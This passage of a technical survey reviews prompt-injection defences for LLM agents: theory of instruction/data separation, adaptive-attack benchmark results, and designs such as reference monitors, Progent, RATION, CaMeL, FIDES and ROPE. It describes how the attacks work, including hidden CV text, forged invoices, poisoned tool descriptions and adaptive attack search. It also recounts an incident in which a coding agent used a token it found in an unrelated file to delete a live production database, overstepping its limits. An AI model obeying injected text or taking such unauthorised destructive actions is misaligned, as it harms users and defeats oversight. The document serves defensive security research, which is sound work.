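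Zverev and colleagues tested how well models separate instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues report that the tests showed current models do not maintain a usable separation, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates one. They conclude that nobody can enforce the separation inside a model. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, which covers only the models and training methods tested. David C is more cautious and says there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection.

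David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers who expect a similar fix may build systems that depend on one. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but even with a fix available, attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer default settings.

### Can anyone prove that training is not enough?

Bhattarai and Vu try to turn this reasoning into a theorem. They first define what a proper separation of commands and data would require:

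1. Trusted software decides whether an input is a command or data from the channel it arrived through, not from its wording.
2. The software can check this before anything runs, and outside text cannot change the result.
3. Nothing that counts as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

A database that receives commands and values separately meets all three conditions. Theorem 3.3 covers systems that rely on a model's judgement instead. It assumes that trusted instructions and outside text reach the model in a single stream of tokens. It also assumes that the system tells them apart using only the tokens' content and the model's own computation, with no label of origin that trusted software has verified.

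The theorem states that an attacker can write text that the model has a non-zero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. This also applies to a second model that screens the input, if it reads the same stream.

"Non-zero probability" is a very weak conclusion. A model that samples its tokens gives almost every possible output some probability, so it might approve an unqualified candidate even if the CV contained no hidden text. The theorem would also be true of a model that an attacker could mislead only once in 10³⁰ attempts, which no company would need to worry about. An attacker also has a non-zero chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption key at the first try, about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Engineers trust such keys because they can calculate that this chance is negligible, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a language model.

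If the model always takes the most probable token, a given text works either every time or never, which makes the theorem a much stronger claim. But the published proof is only a sketch. Bhattarai and Vu start from the premise that any decision based on content is a rule of thumb about meaning. They then assert that attackers can always forge text that satisfies such a rule, which is almost the same as the conclusion.

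The premise is also false for some decisions based on content. For example, software could accept a command only if it began with a long secret password. This rule checks only content, yet an attacker without the password could satisfy it only by a lucky guess. A language model might not apply the rule consistently, but a proof would have to show that it doesn't.

The theorem also would not apply to a model in which trusted software gave every token a separate label of origin that no text could change, because the theorem assumes there is no such label. This model would have to learn from examples how to use the labels, so it might still follow an instruction labelled as outside text. It would then break the third condition even though nobody had forged anything.

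Despite these objections, training alone still offers no guarantee. Developers can measure how often a trained model resists the attacks they try, but they have no proof that it will resist every text an attacker could write. The critics' argument depends only on this lack of a guarantee. Bhattarai and Vu accept that trained defences can reduce the number of successful attacks, and that not every system will be compromised.

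### How trained defences and filters hold up

Developers have often tested their defences against a fixed list of known attack texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they face. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used large amounts of computing power to run software that repeatedly revised its attacks in response to the results. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

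Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, and the table gives results for seven of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
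| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1 percent of the time against the two defences that change the prompt and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign had learned to resist attacks like those in its training examples, but this resistance did not carry over to new ones.

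Filters failed because many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages. A filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that perfectly separated attacks from harmless text on standard benchmarks but missed 69 percent of the attacks on a different one.

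On a subset of the tests, the human attackers together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

The attackers had some generous advantages. For example, when they tested filters, their software had access to each filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious, which a real attacker often would not have. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these percentages, because the tests differed. The results show that a determined, well-resourced attacker could defeat these defences, but not how often an ordinary company would suffer a successful attack.

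Training may still help despite these results. Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition models have become meaningfully more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against them during training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, in which one model learns to attack others while they learn to resist it. With this training, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on a prompt-injection benchmark as GPT-5.5, a model four months older, according to The Hacker News (2026).

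### Attack rates for current models

A single success rate can be misleading because an attacker can usually try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks. Against Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Rates for rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92 percent.

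If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded about 38 percent of the time with ten attempts and 99 percent with a hundred. The actual rates were lower, so attempts on the same target must tend to succeed or fail together. For example, suppose 37 percent of the targets resisted every attack, and each attempt on the others had a 7.5 percent chance of success. Attackers would then succeed about 4.7, 34 and 63 percent of the time with one, ten and a hundred attempts, which almost exactly matches the actual rates. The real pattern is probably less tidy. The correlation is only partly reassuring, because although some targets may be very hard to attack, an attacker who is free to choose can look for an easier one.

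Models' resistance to prompt injection improved greatly but unevenly in 2026. The next table gives results for Anthropic's models, mostly from the system cards in which the company reports its tests of each new model. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 and the coding result for Opus 4.8. *Section 8*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the figures for that model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results of Gray Swan's test for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Where a source reports results both with and without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds around its models, the table uses the results without them.

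| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6 |
| Mythos Preview | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 0.43 |
| Mythos Preview | General test | 1 | about 0.1 |
| Mythos Preview | General test | 100 | 4.8 |
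| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03 |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0 |

When attackers had a hundred attempts, their success rate fell from 63 percent against Opus 4.5 to about 5 percent against Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The two tests may not have used the same attacks, so this is only a rough measure of progress. In web browsing, where the comparison is closer, attackers succeeded in about 80 percent of test environments against Opus 4.6 but in only one of 148 against Mythos Preview.

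The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in coding, and none of the 6,000 attempts in Irarrázaval's email challenge got it to reveal its secrets. But when it operated a computer through its screen, more than one attempt in six succeeded. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, which is still better than even.

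Newer models do not always score better. In coding, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on a single attempt 7.03 percent of the time, or 2.09 percent with safeguards, while the rate for the older Opus 4.6 was zero. The later test may have used stronger attacks, which can raise the success rate even for an unchanged model.

Opus 5, released in July 2026, did best in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If these were a fair sample of future attacks, the true success rate of attacks would be below about 2.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. However, Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is robust.

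Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also reports that in some cases Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Work since then has made successful attacks much rarer but has not produced a guarantee against them.

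### When a low success rate is good enough

Developers who rely on training models to resist prompt injection can reply that many systems don't need a guarantee. A low rate of successful attacks may be acceptable if attempts are few, someone is watching for them, and the owner can undo the damage. David C similarly treats prompt injection as a risk to manage, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

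The risk depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attack has a 0.1 percent chance of success, a small company that receives one attack a month can expect a successful one about every 83 years, while a service that receives 1,000 attacks a day can expect one every day. The owner cannot choose how many attacks arrive, and the number may rise sharply once an agent has access to something valuable.

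Monitoring can stop an attack before it succeeds. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine their text, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack. The owner can then block the sender or switch off the agent. But anyone can buy access to the same commercial model, build a similar agent and test texts on it in private. Monitoring then helps less, because the owner of the real agent may see only the attempt that works.

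Whether the damage is reversible depends mostly on what the agent can do. Bhattarai and Vu single out agents that read outside text, have access to private data and can act on the outside world, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. A recruitment model that reads one CV at a time and only returns a score can do little harm. If a sentence hidden in a CV gets an unqualified candidate an interview, the company loses an hour, and the interviewer will probably notice the mistake. An agent with all three abilities could send customers' records to a stranger, and nobody could reliably get them back.

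The reply is therefore strong for the recruitment model and for many assistants whose work a person reviews. It is much weaker for an agent with wide permissions and many users. If an attacker puts malicious text on a popular website and a million agents read it, a success rate of 0.1 percent would compromise about 1,000 of them. Better training could reduce that number, but limiting what each compromised agent can do requires enforcement outside the model.

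## Checking every action before it happens

A manipulated model can write anything, but its text has no effect on a bank account or a database until software carries out a tool call. A company can have ordinary software check every call against a written policy before it is carried out. This software only has to recognise calls that the policy forbids, so it can block them without detecting the attack that caused them.

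### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share computers and run their own programs on them. Most defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine and did little against a malicious user who already had an account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building systems around a reference monitor. (This is James Anderson, not the Ross Anderson who wrote about the bank's cash machines.)

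The monitor consults a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, device or other program. Each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. Before each access, the monitor looks up the cell and refuses any action not listed there. An agent that pays invoices might have permission to read the inbox but not to change the payroll file.

Anderson set three requirements:

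- **The system must always invoke the monitor.** Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and people then have to verify that program too.
- **The monitor must be tamper-proof.** If an attacker can change it, its verdicts are worthless.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case.

The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, shows how hard it is to meet all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A language model that screens another model's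 actions can't be verified either, since nobody can analyse it completely.

Anderson rejected attack tests as a substitute for verification, because a failed attack does not show that a system is secure. Every team of testers Anderson knew of had broken in.

The concept also assumes that the system has correctly identified the user. That is harder with an agent, because it works under its owner's account even when it follows a stranger's instructions.

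### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu apply the reference monitor to agents in a design called Trinity. It combines a gate on actions with labels on data and separates the component that reads outside text from the one that carries out privileged actions.

The gate works from a finite list of action types. For a research assistant with access to email, the list includes retrieving and summarising documents, saving notes to memory, `SendEmail`, and `Declassify`, which releases confidential material. Each action goes through three phases:

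1. **Propose.** The model chooses an action from the list and fills in its parameters, such as the recipient, subject and text of an email. It cannot send a command directly to the mail server.
2. **Decide.** A program that contains no language model compares the proposal with the policy, taking into account facts such as who the user is. It returns "allow" or "deny".
3. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", another trusted program turns the proposal into a real tool call.

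Bhattarai and Vu give three sample rules for this assistant:

- An email may not contain confidential material unless a `Declassify` action came first.
- If the latest input came from an untrusted source, the assistant may not read confidential files until the user confirms.
- The assistant may not save one user's information in memory that other users share.

Suppose an attacker hides text in a PDF telling the assistant to email the user's private login key to a stranger. The model may obey and propose the email. The gate denies it because the key is confidential and nobody has declassified it, and a log records the refusal.

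The owner would still have to add a rule to the sample policy requiring a person to confirm every `Declassify`. `Declassify` is itself on the list of actions, so without that rule a manipulated model could propose it first and then propose the email.

### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu state the gate's guarantee as Theorem 4.1. Let σ be the function that decides on each proposal. If σ is deterministic, correctly implemented and free of language models, and if every action has to pass through it, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute

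- an action that is not on the list, or
- an action for which σ returns "deny".

This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, so the hard part is making them true. Suppose the policy allows emails only to addresses that begin with `finance@company.com`, and a model enters the recipient as `finance@company.com, eve@evil.com`. The gate approves the text, but the mail program sends the message to both addresses. Bhattarai and Vu therefore include the programs that read proposals and translate them into tool calls among the parts an owner has to trust, along with the policy engine, the label checker and the log.

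Even perfect code enforces only the policy it receives, so the theorem does not cover harmful uses of permitted actions, such as paying the forged invoice for 400 euros.

Permitted actions can also add up to harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service. An attacker plants a log entry that makes the agent restart it repeatedly. The policy permits each restart, but together they keep the service offline. A gate can prevent this if it counts restarts and allows, for instance, only two an hour, but someone has to think of that limit beforehand.

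Bhattarai and Vu concede that designing a gate is difficult, because no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary series of actions is safe. But the gate only has to check whether the policy permits an action, which is easier. Their proposed targets are for a gate to wrongly block fewer than 5 percent of harmless actions, reduce task success by less than 10 percent, and typically decide within 50 milliseconds.

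### A new policy for each task

An assistant that does many jobs needs to send email for some but not others. A policy that permits everything any job might need will also permit many attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts a separate policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it.

Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. A rule might allow posts on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but only to a user called "alice". A call goes through if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. The software blocks everything else.

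In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. Before the agent reads any outside text, the policy model drafts a policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes adding tools that read email, look up the account and post messages. These are new permissions, so they need approval.
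3. The agent learns that the account is called "alice". The policy model proposes limiting posts to that name, and the software applies the change automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so the software blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to "alice", which the policy allows.

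The attacker's email might also fool the policy model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding. To catch this, a solver compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the software applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals, no matter what errors the policy model makes.

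The solver cannot check whether a change makes sense. After the second step, the agent is allowed to post to anyone on Slack. If an attacker then got the policy model to limit posts to "eve" instead of "alice", the solver would accept the change because it only removes permissions.

### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Without updates to the initial policy, the rate fell to 2.5 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent with updates. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled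 those of legitimate tools.

For these tests, the software approved every request for new permissions to simulate a careless user. The headline figures therefore measure how well GPT-4o drafts policies and do not reflect the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. The researchers also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, since the task's permissions allow it to book a hotel.

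In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy model. They also tried an adaptive attack, which aimed to get the malicious action past the policy model by describing it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs. The figures for completed tasks come from runs with the standard attack.

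| Application | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Progent | Adaptive attacks succeeded, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

Progent again stopped most attacks, but the agent completed 40 percent fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Part of the drop in completed tasks is probably due to a small model writing poor policies, since the drop was small with GPT-4o.

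The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote the attack by hand rather than using the kind of automated search that broke the trained defences and filters. They also did not try attacks that use only permitted tools, the obvious way around a gate. The test covered eight user tasks per application, and the office tasks cannot show whether Progent improves security because no attack succeeded there even without it.

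The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products on the same principle, so the company has a commercial interest in a good result. But they report the drawbacks plainly and describe their result as one small data point.

### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Du and colleagues, at Perplexity and Purdue University, tested Progent on newer benchmarks while developing a rival system. DTap covers 14 fields of work, and its attacks come from an automated attacker. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plans as it learns more. All figures are percentages from runs under attack.

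| Benchmark | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5 | 7.1 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| DTap | 38.7 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 63.4 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 | 2.2 | 55.1 | 4.1 |

Progent's policies were evidently too broad on DTap, because they let through most of the attacks that worked without a defence. On AgentDyn they were so narrow that the agent could hardly finish anything. The gate enforced its rules in both cases, and the difference came from the rules the policy model wrote.

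The rival system, RATION, takes limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum of three emails. It also compares the agent's activity with records of similar tasks and interrupts the agent if it makes unusually many calls. On AgentDyn, RATION lowered the attack success rate to 1.4 percent without reducing the number of completed tasks. On DTap, 16.5 percent of attacks still succeeded.

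In one part of DTap, tailoring attacks to RATION raised their success rate from 6.4 percent to as much as 15.7 percent. Most of the successful attacks exploited the descriptions that tell the agent what each tool does, which RATION's design had assumed were trustworthy. After the researchers added software to restore the original descriptions, the rate fell to 1.2 percent. Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof therefore also has to cover whatever the monitor relies on.

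Progent lets a company set fixed rules that override the model's drafts, for example that no agent may ever send money abroad. The design in *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) goes further and allows an action only if the policies of the original request, the tool and the organisation all permit it. No later step can add a permission, so an agent cannot get access to another tool if it turns out to need one halfway through a task. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends.

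A company has little to help it choose between such systems. Roesner (2026) notes in *Formal Guide to AIOracles* that proposals for limiting agents' permissions are hard to compare because they have no common formal basis.

### Asking a person

When a rule cannot settle whether an action is acceptable, the software can ask the user. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates requested new permissions. When a person reviewed the first policy and each of these requests, no attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients or miss a malicious address.

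Real users get tired of being asked for approval. If an agent makes 20 requests a day and an attacker is behind one request a year, the user has to notice one bad request among 7,300, after months in which approving was always right. Narisetty and colleagues add that an attacker can target the user's judgement directly, for instance by making a malicious request look routine.

Some tasks make it hard to avoid asking the user for approval. If a user tells an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the agent has to act on text from a stranger. A fixed rule can limit the agent to creating calendar entries, but it cannot prevent the agent from adding a fake meeting.

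Approval is therefore most useful when requests are rare and specific. A user can answer "Pay 400 euros to this new account?" but has almost nothing to judge by when asked "Allow the agent to use the payment tool?"

### The database that an agent deleted

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting some storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That storage held the live data, and within nine seconds both the data and its backups were deleted.

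The agent had found a token, a digital key to Railway's service, in an unrelated file. Railway's software accepted the token without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's settings but, as at Replit, those rules were only text for the model to read. Railway later recovered the data.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account. If the token had been valid only for the test version, Railway's software would have rejected the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway is now reassessing how finely customers can limit their tokens.

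A sandbox could also have stopped the deletion. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can reach only the files and network addresses its owner has approved. The agent would not have needed the file with the token or a connection to Railway's live systems to do its work.

A gate that checks only the names of tools might not have helped. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, and the shell tool has the same name whether a command lists files or deletes a database. Shi and colleagues report a related weakness in the version of Progent that is easiest to install. It sits outside the agent and cannot check the agent's built-in tools, so some tool calls bypass the monitor.

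The enforcing software can also be flawed or misconfigured. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions through the programming interface the agent used were immediate and final. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

Du and colleagues tested a situation that, like the PocketOS incident, involved no attack. An agent requested a web page and got an ordinary "not found" error. Without a defence, agents responded unsafely in 83.3 percent of runs, for example by probing addresses the user had not mentioned. Progent lowered this to 58.3 percent and RATION to zero.

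Railway's delay would have limited the damage without anyone having to foresee the agent's mistake or approve each deletion. But a delay works only for actions that software can hold back or reverse.

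## Tracking which data may influence an action

A gate that limits payments to 500 euros lets the forged 400-euro invoice through, because only the account number is wrong. A stricter rule could allow payments only to known accounts, but then the agent could never pay a new supplier.

Such an attack can look ordinary. In one test in *AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), a user asked an agent to pay the bill in a file that an attacker had edited. At first the attacker's text was addressed directly to the agent, and PIGuard, a filter, removed most of it. Software then rewrote the attack as part of the bill, with a verification fee of 0.01, the attacker's account number and a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard removed nothing, and the agent paid. A rule about actions has little basis for blocking this payment, because the user asked for a payment and the account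 number was supposed to come from the file.

Information-flow control adds the missing check by labelling data with its source. Anything derived from labelled data gets a matching label, so the labels show where the account number came from.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them under placeholder names. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

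1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. It then asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model handles only the names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because software can check its answer and pass it on to the privileged model.

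Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind also pointed out a security flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there, even though the attacker's text never entered its input.

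### Paying a bill with CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers built a system called CaMeL to fix this flaw. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, then runs the program with an interpreter that tracks where every value came from. For the request "Pay the bill in bill.txt", the program might look like this:

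```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
payee = ask_reader("Find the account number", bill)
amount = ask_reader("Find the total", bill)
send_money(payee, amount)
```

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request alone. It has not seen the bill, so nothing in the bill can add a line to the program.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and labels `bill` as coming from a file that outsiders can edit.
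3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the account number and the total. The interpreter gives both the same label as the bill. If the bill contains a malicious instruction, this model may obey it and return the attacker's account number.
4. Before sending any money, the interpreter checks a policy. Suppose the policy accepts a payee only from the user or from a list of trusted accounts. This payee came from the file, so the interpreter stops and asks the user to approve the payment.

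If the labels and the policy are right, nothing in the bill can make the agent pay an unapproved account. But a genuine bill from a new supplier gets the same treatment, because the label records where the account number came from, not whether it is correct. If the user had typed it in the request, the payment would have gone straight through.

Most of the protection comes from checking the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off. The planner and the reader were still separate, but 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

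Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's developers list as a limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do it and admits he hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system. Developers also have to prepare the tools. The planner writes its program before any tool has returned output, so it needs a description of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's tool descriptions lacked this information. Its researchers had to add it, which they consider a modest, one-time job.

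### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the software combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

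FIDES uses these labels in two kinds of policy. The first allows a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence it. The second allows a message only if all its recipients may read everything in it. An attacker can still manipulate the agent under the second policy, but the agent can't send the budget to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes its whole program at the start. FIDES stores untrusted text in variables to hide it from the planning model. If the model opens one of these variables, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks any later action that requires trust.

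Sometimes the planner needs only one fact about the hidden text. Suppose a user writes, "Check my last three emails for a meeting request, and if there is one, add it to my calendar." The planner can have a second model read the emails and answer only "yes" or "no", with constrained decoding to block anything else. An attacker can change the answer but cannot fit an instruction into it. A company can then decide that the answer is safe enough to act on, though the attacker may still be able to put a fake meeting in the calendar.

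Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in runs without an attack, averaged over the four applications, and the number of attacks that succeeded in separate runs. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| System | Tasks completed (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 84 | 152 |
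| Ordinary agent with policies | 42 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 61 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 50 | 0 |

Hiding text in variables therefore recovered some, but far from all, of the work the policies had blocked. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with policies doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were intentional, because banking tasks often require the agent to read a file and do what it says. The version tested did not restrict answers to "yes" or "no", since few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so these results do not measure how well that restriction works.

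### Choosing trusted sources for each task

A rule that a payee may never come from an email blocks a lot of legitimate work, while a rule that it always may offers no protection. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe a system that picks the rule to suit the request. Its developers first list every tool that can change something, along with the parameters that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, the system then takes three steps:

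1. A language model reads the user's request and other trusted information, but no outside text, and chooses a rule for each of these parameters. A rule might require the payee to appear in the request itself. It might also accept a payee from a sender the user named, or from the user's own records, such as past payments.
2. The agent works as usual and can read everything. Ordinary software records where each text came from.
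3. Before an action, the software checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a text that the rule accepts. For example, `evil.com` does not count as appearing in `notevil.com`.

If a user asks the agent to reply to Lily, an email counts as Lily's only if the mail system has verified the sender. A name in the message is not enough. Because anyone might have written in a file or web page, neither counts unless the software can trace the whole text to a verified author, even if the user names the file. ROPE would therefore refuse an account number that appears only in the bill. But if its rule accepts the user's payment records, it can pay a regular supplier's bill without asking and still refuse the forged one.

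Ma and colleagues prove that, under such a rule, a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach a parameter. The proof assumes that verified senders are who they appear to be, that the user's records contain no data from attackers, and that the list of harmful parameters is complete. They also prove that rewording an attack cannot change the verdict on a given value, which is a clear advantage over filters. An attacker might still get the agent to choose the wrong value from a trusted source. For instance, if the records contain two suppliers, a sentence in the bill might lead the agent to pay the wrong one.

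### What restricted designs give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents that resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers accept that agents built this way cannot do every kind of task.

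| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to what an action returns |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Changing the plan later |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as "yes" or "no" | Any detail that the simple answer leaves out |
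| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only under placeholder names | Planning around what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Handling situations the program did not foresee |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Replies that draw on the prompt's details |

For a single, well-defined job, these losses can be small. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department, a separate model can check whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can then at most be wrongly included. Context minimisation suits a car dealership whose customers try to talk its chatbot into a discount. The software turns the customer's message into a search for current offers and then deletes the message, so the model that writes the quote never receives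 the customer's demands.

### How the defences hold up

In its developers' own tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

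AutoDojo is a harder test because its attacks are adaptive. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes an attack and revises it over six rounds. Its only feedback is how often the attack worked, and it is not told which defence is in use. Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against ten defences and five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel applications. The table shows results for six of the defences with GPT-4o-mini, in percent.

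| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | Has a model delete instructions from outside text | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
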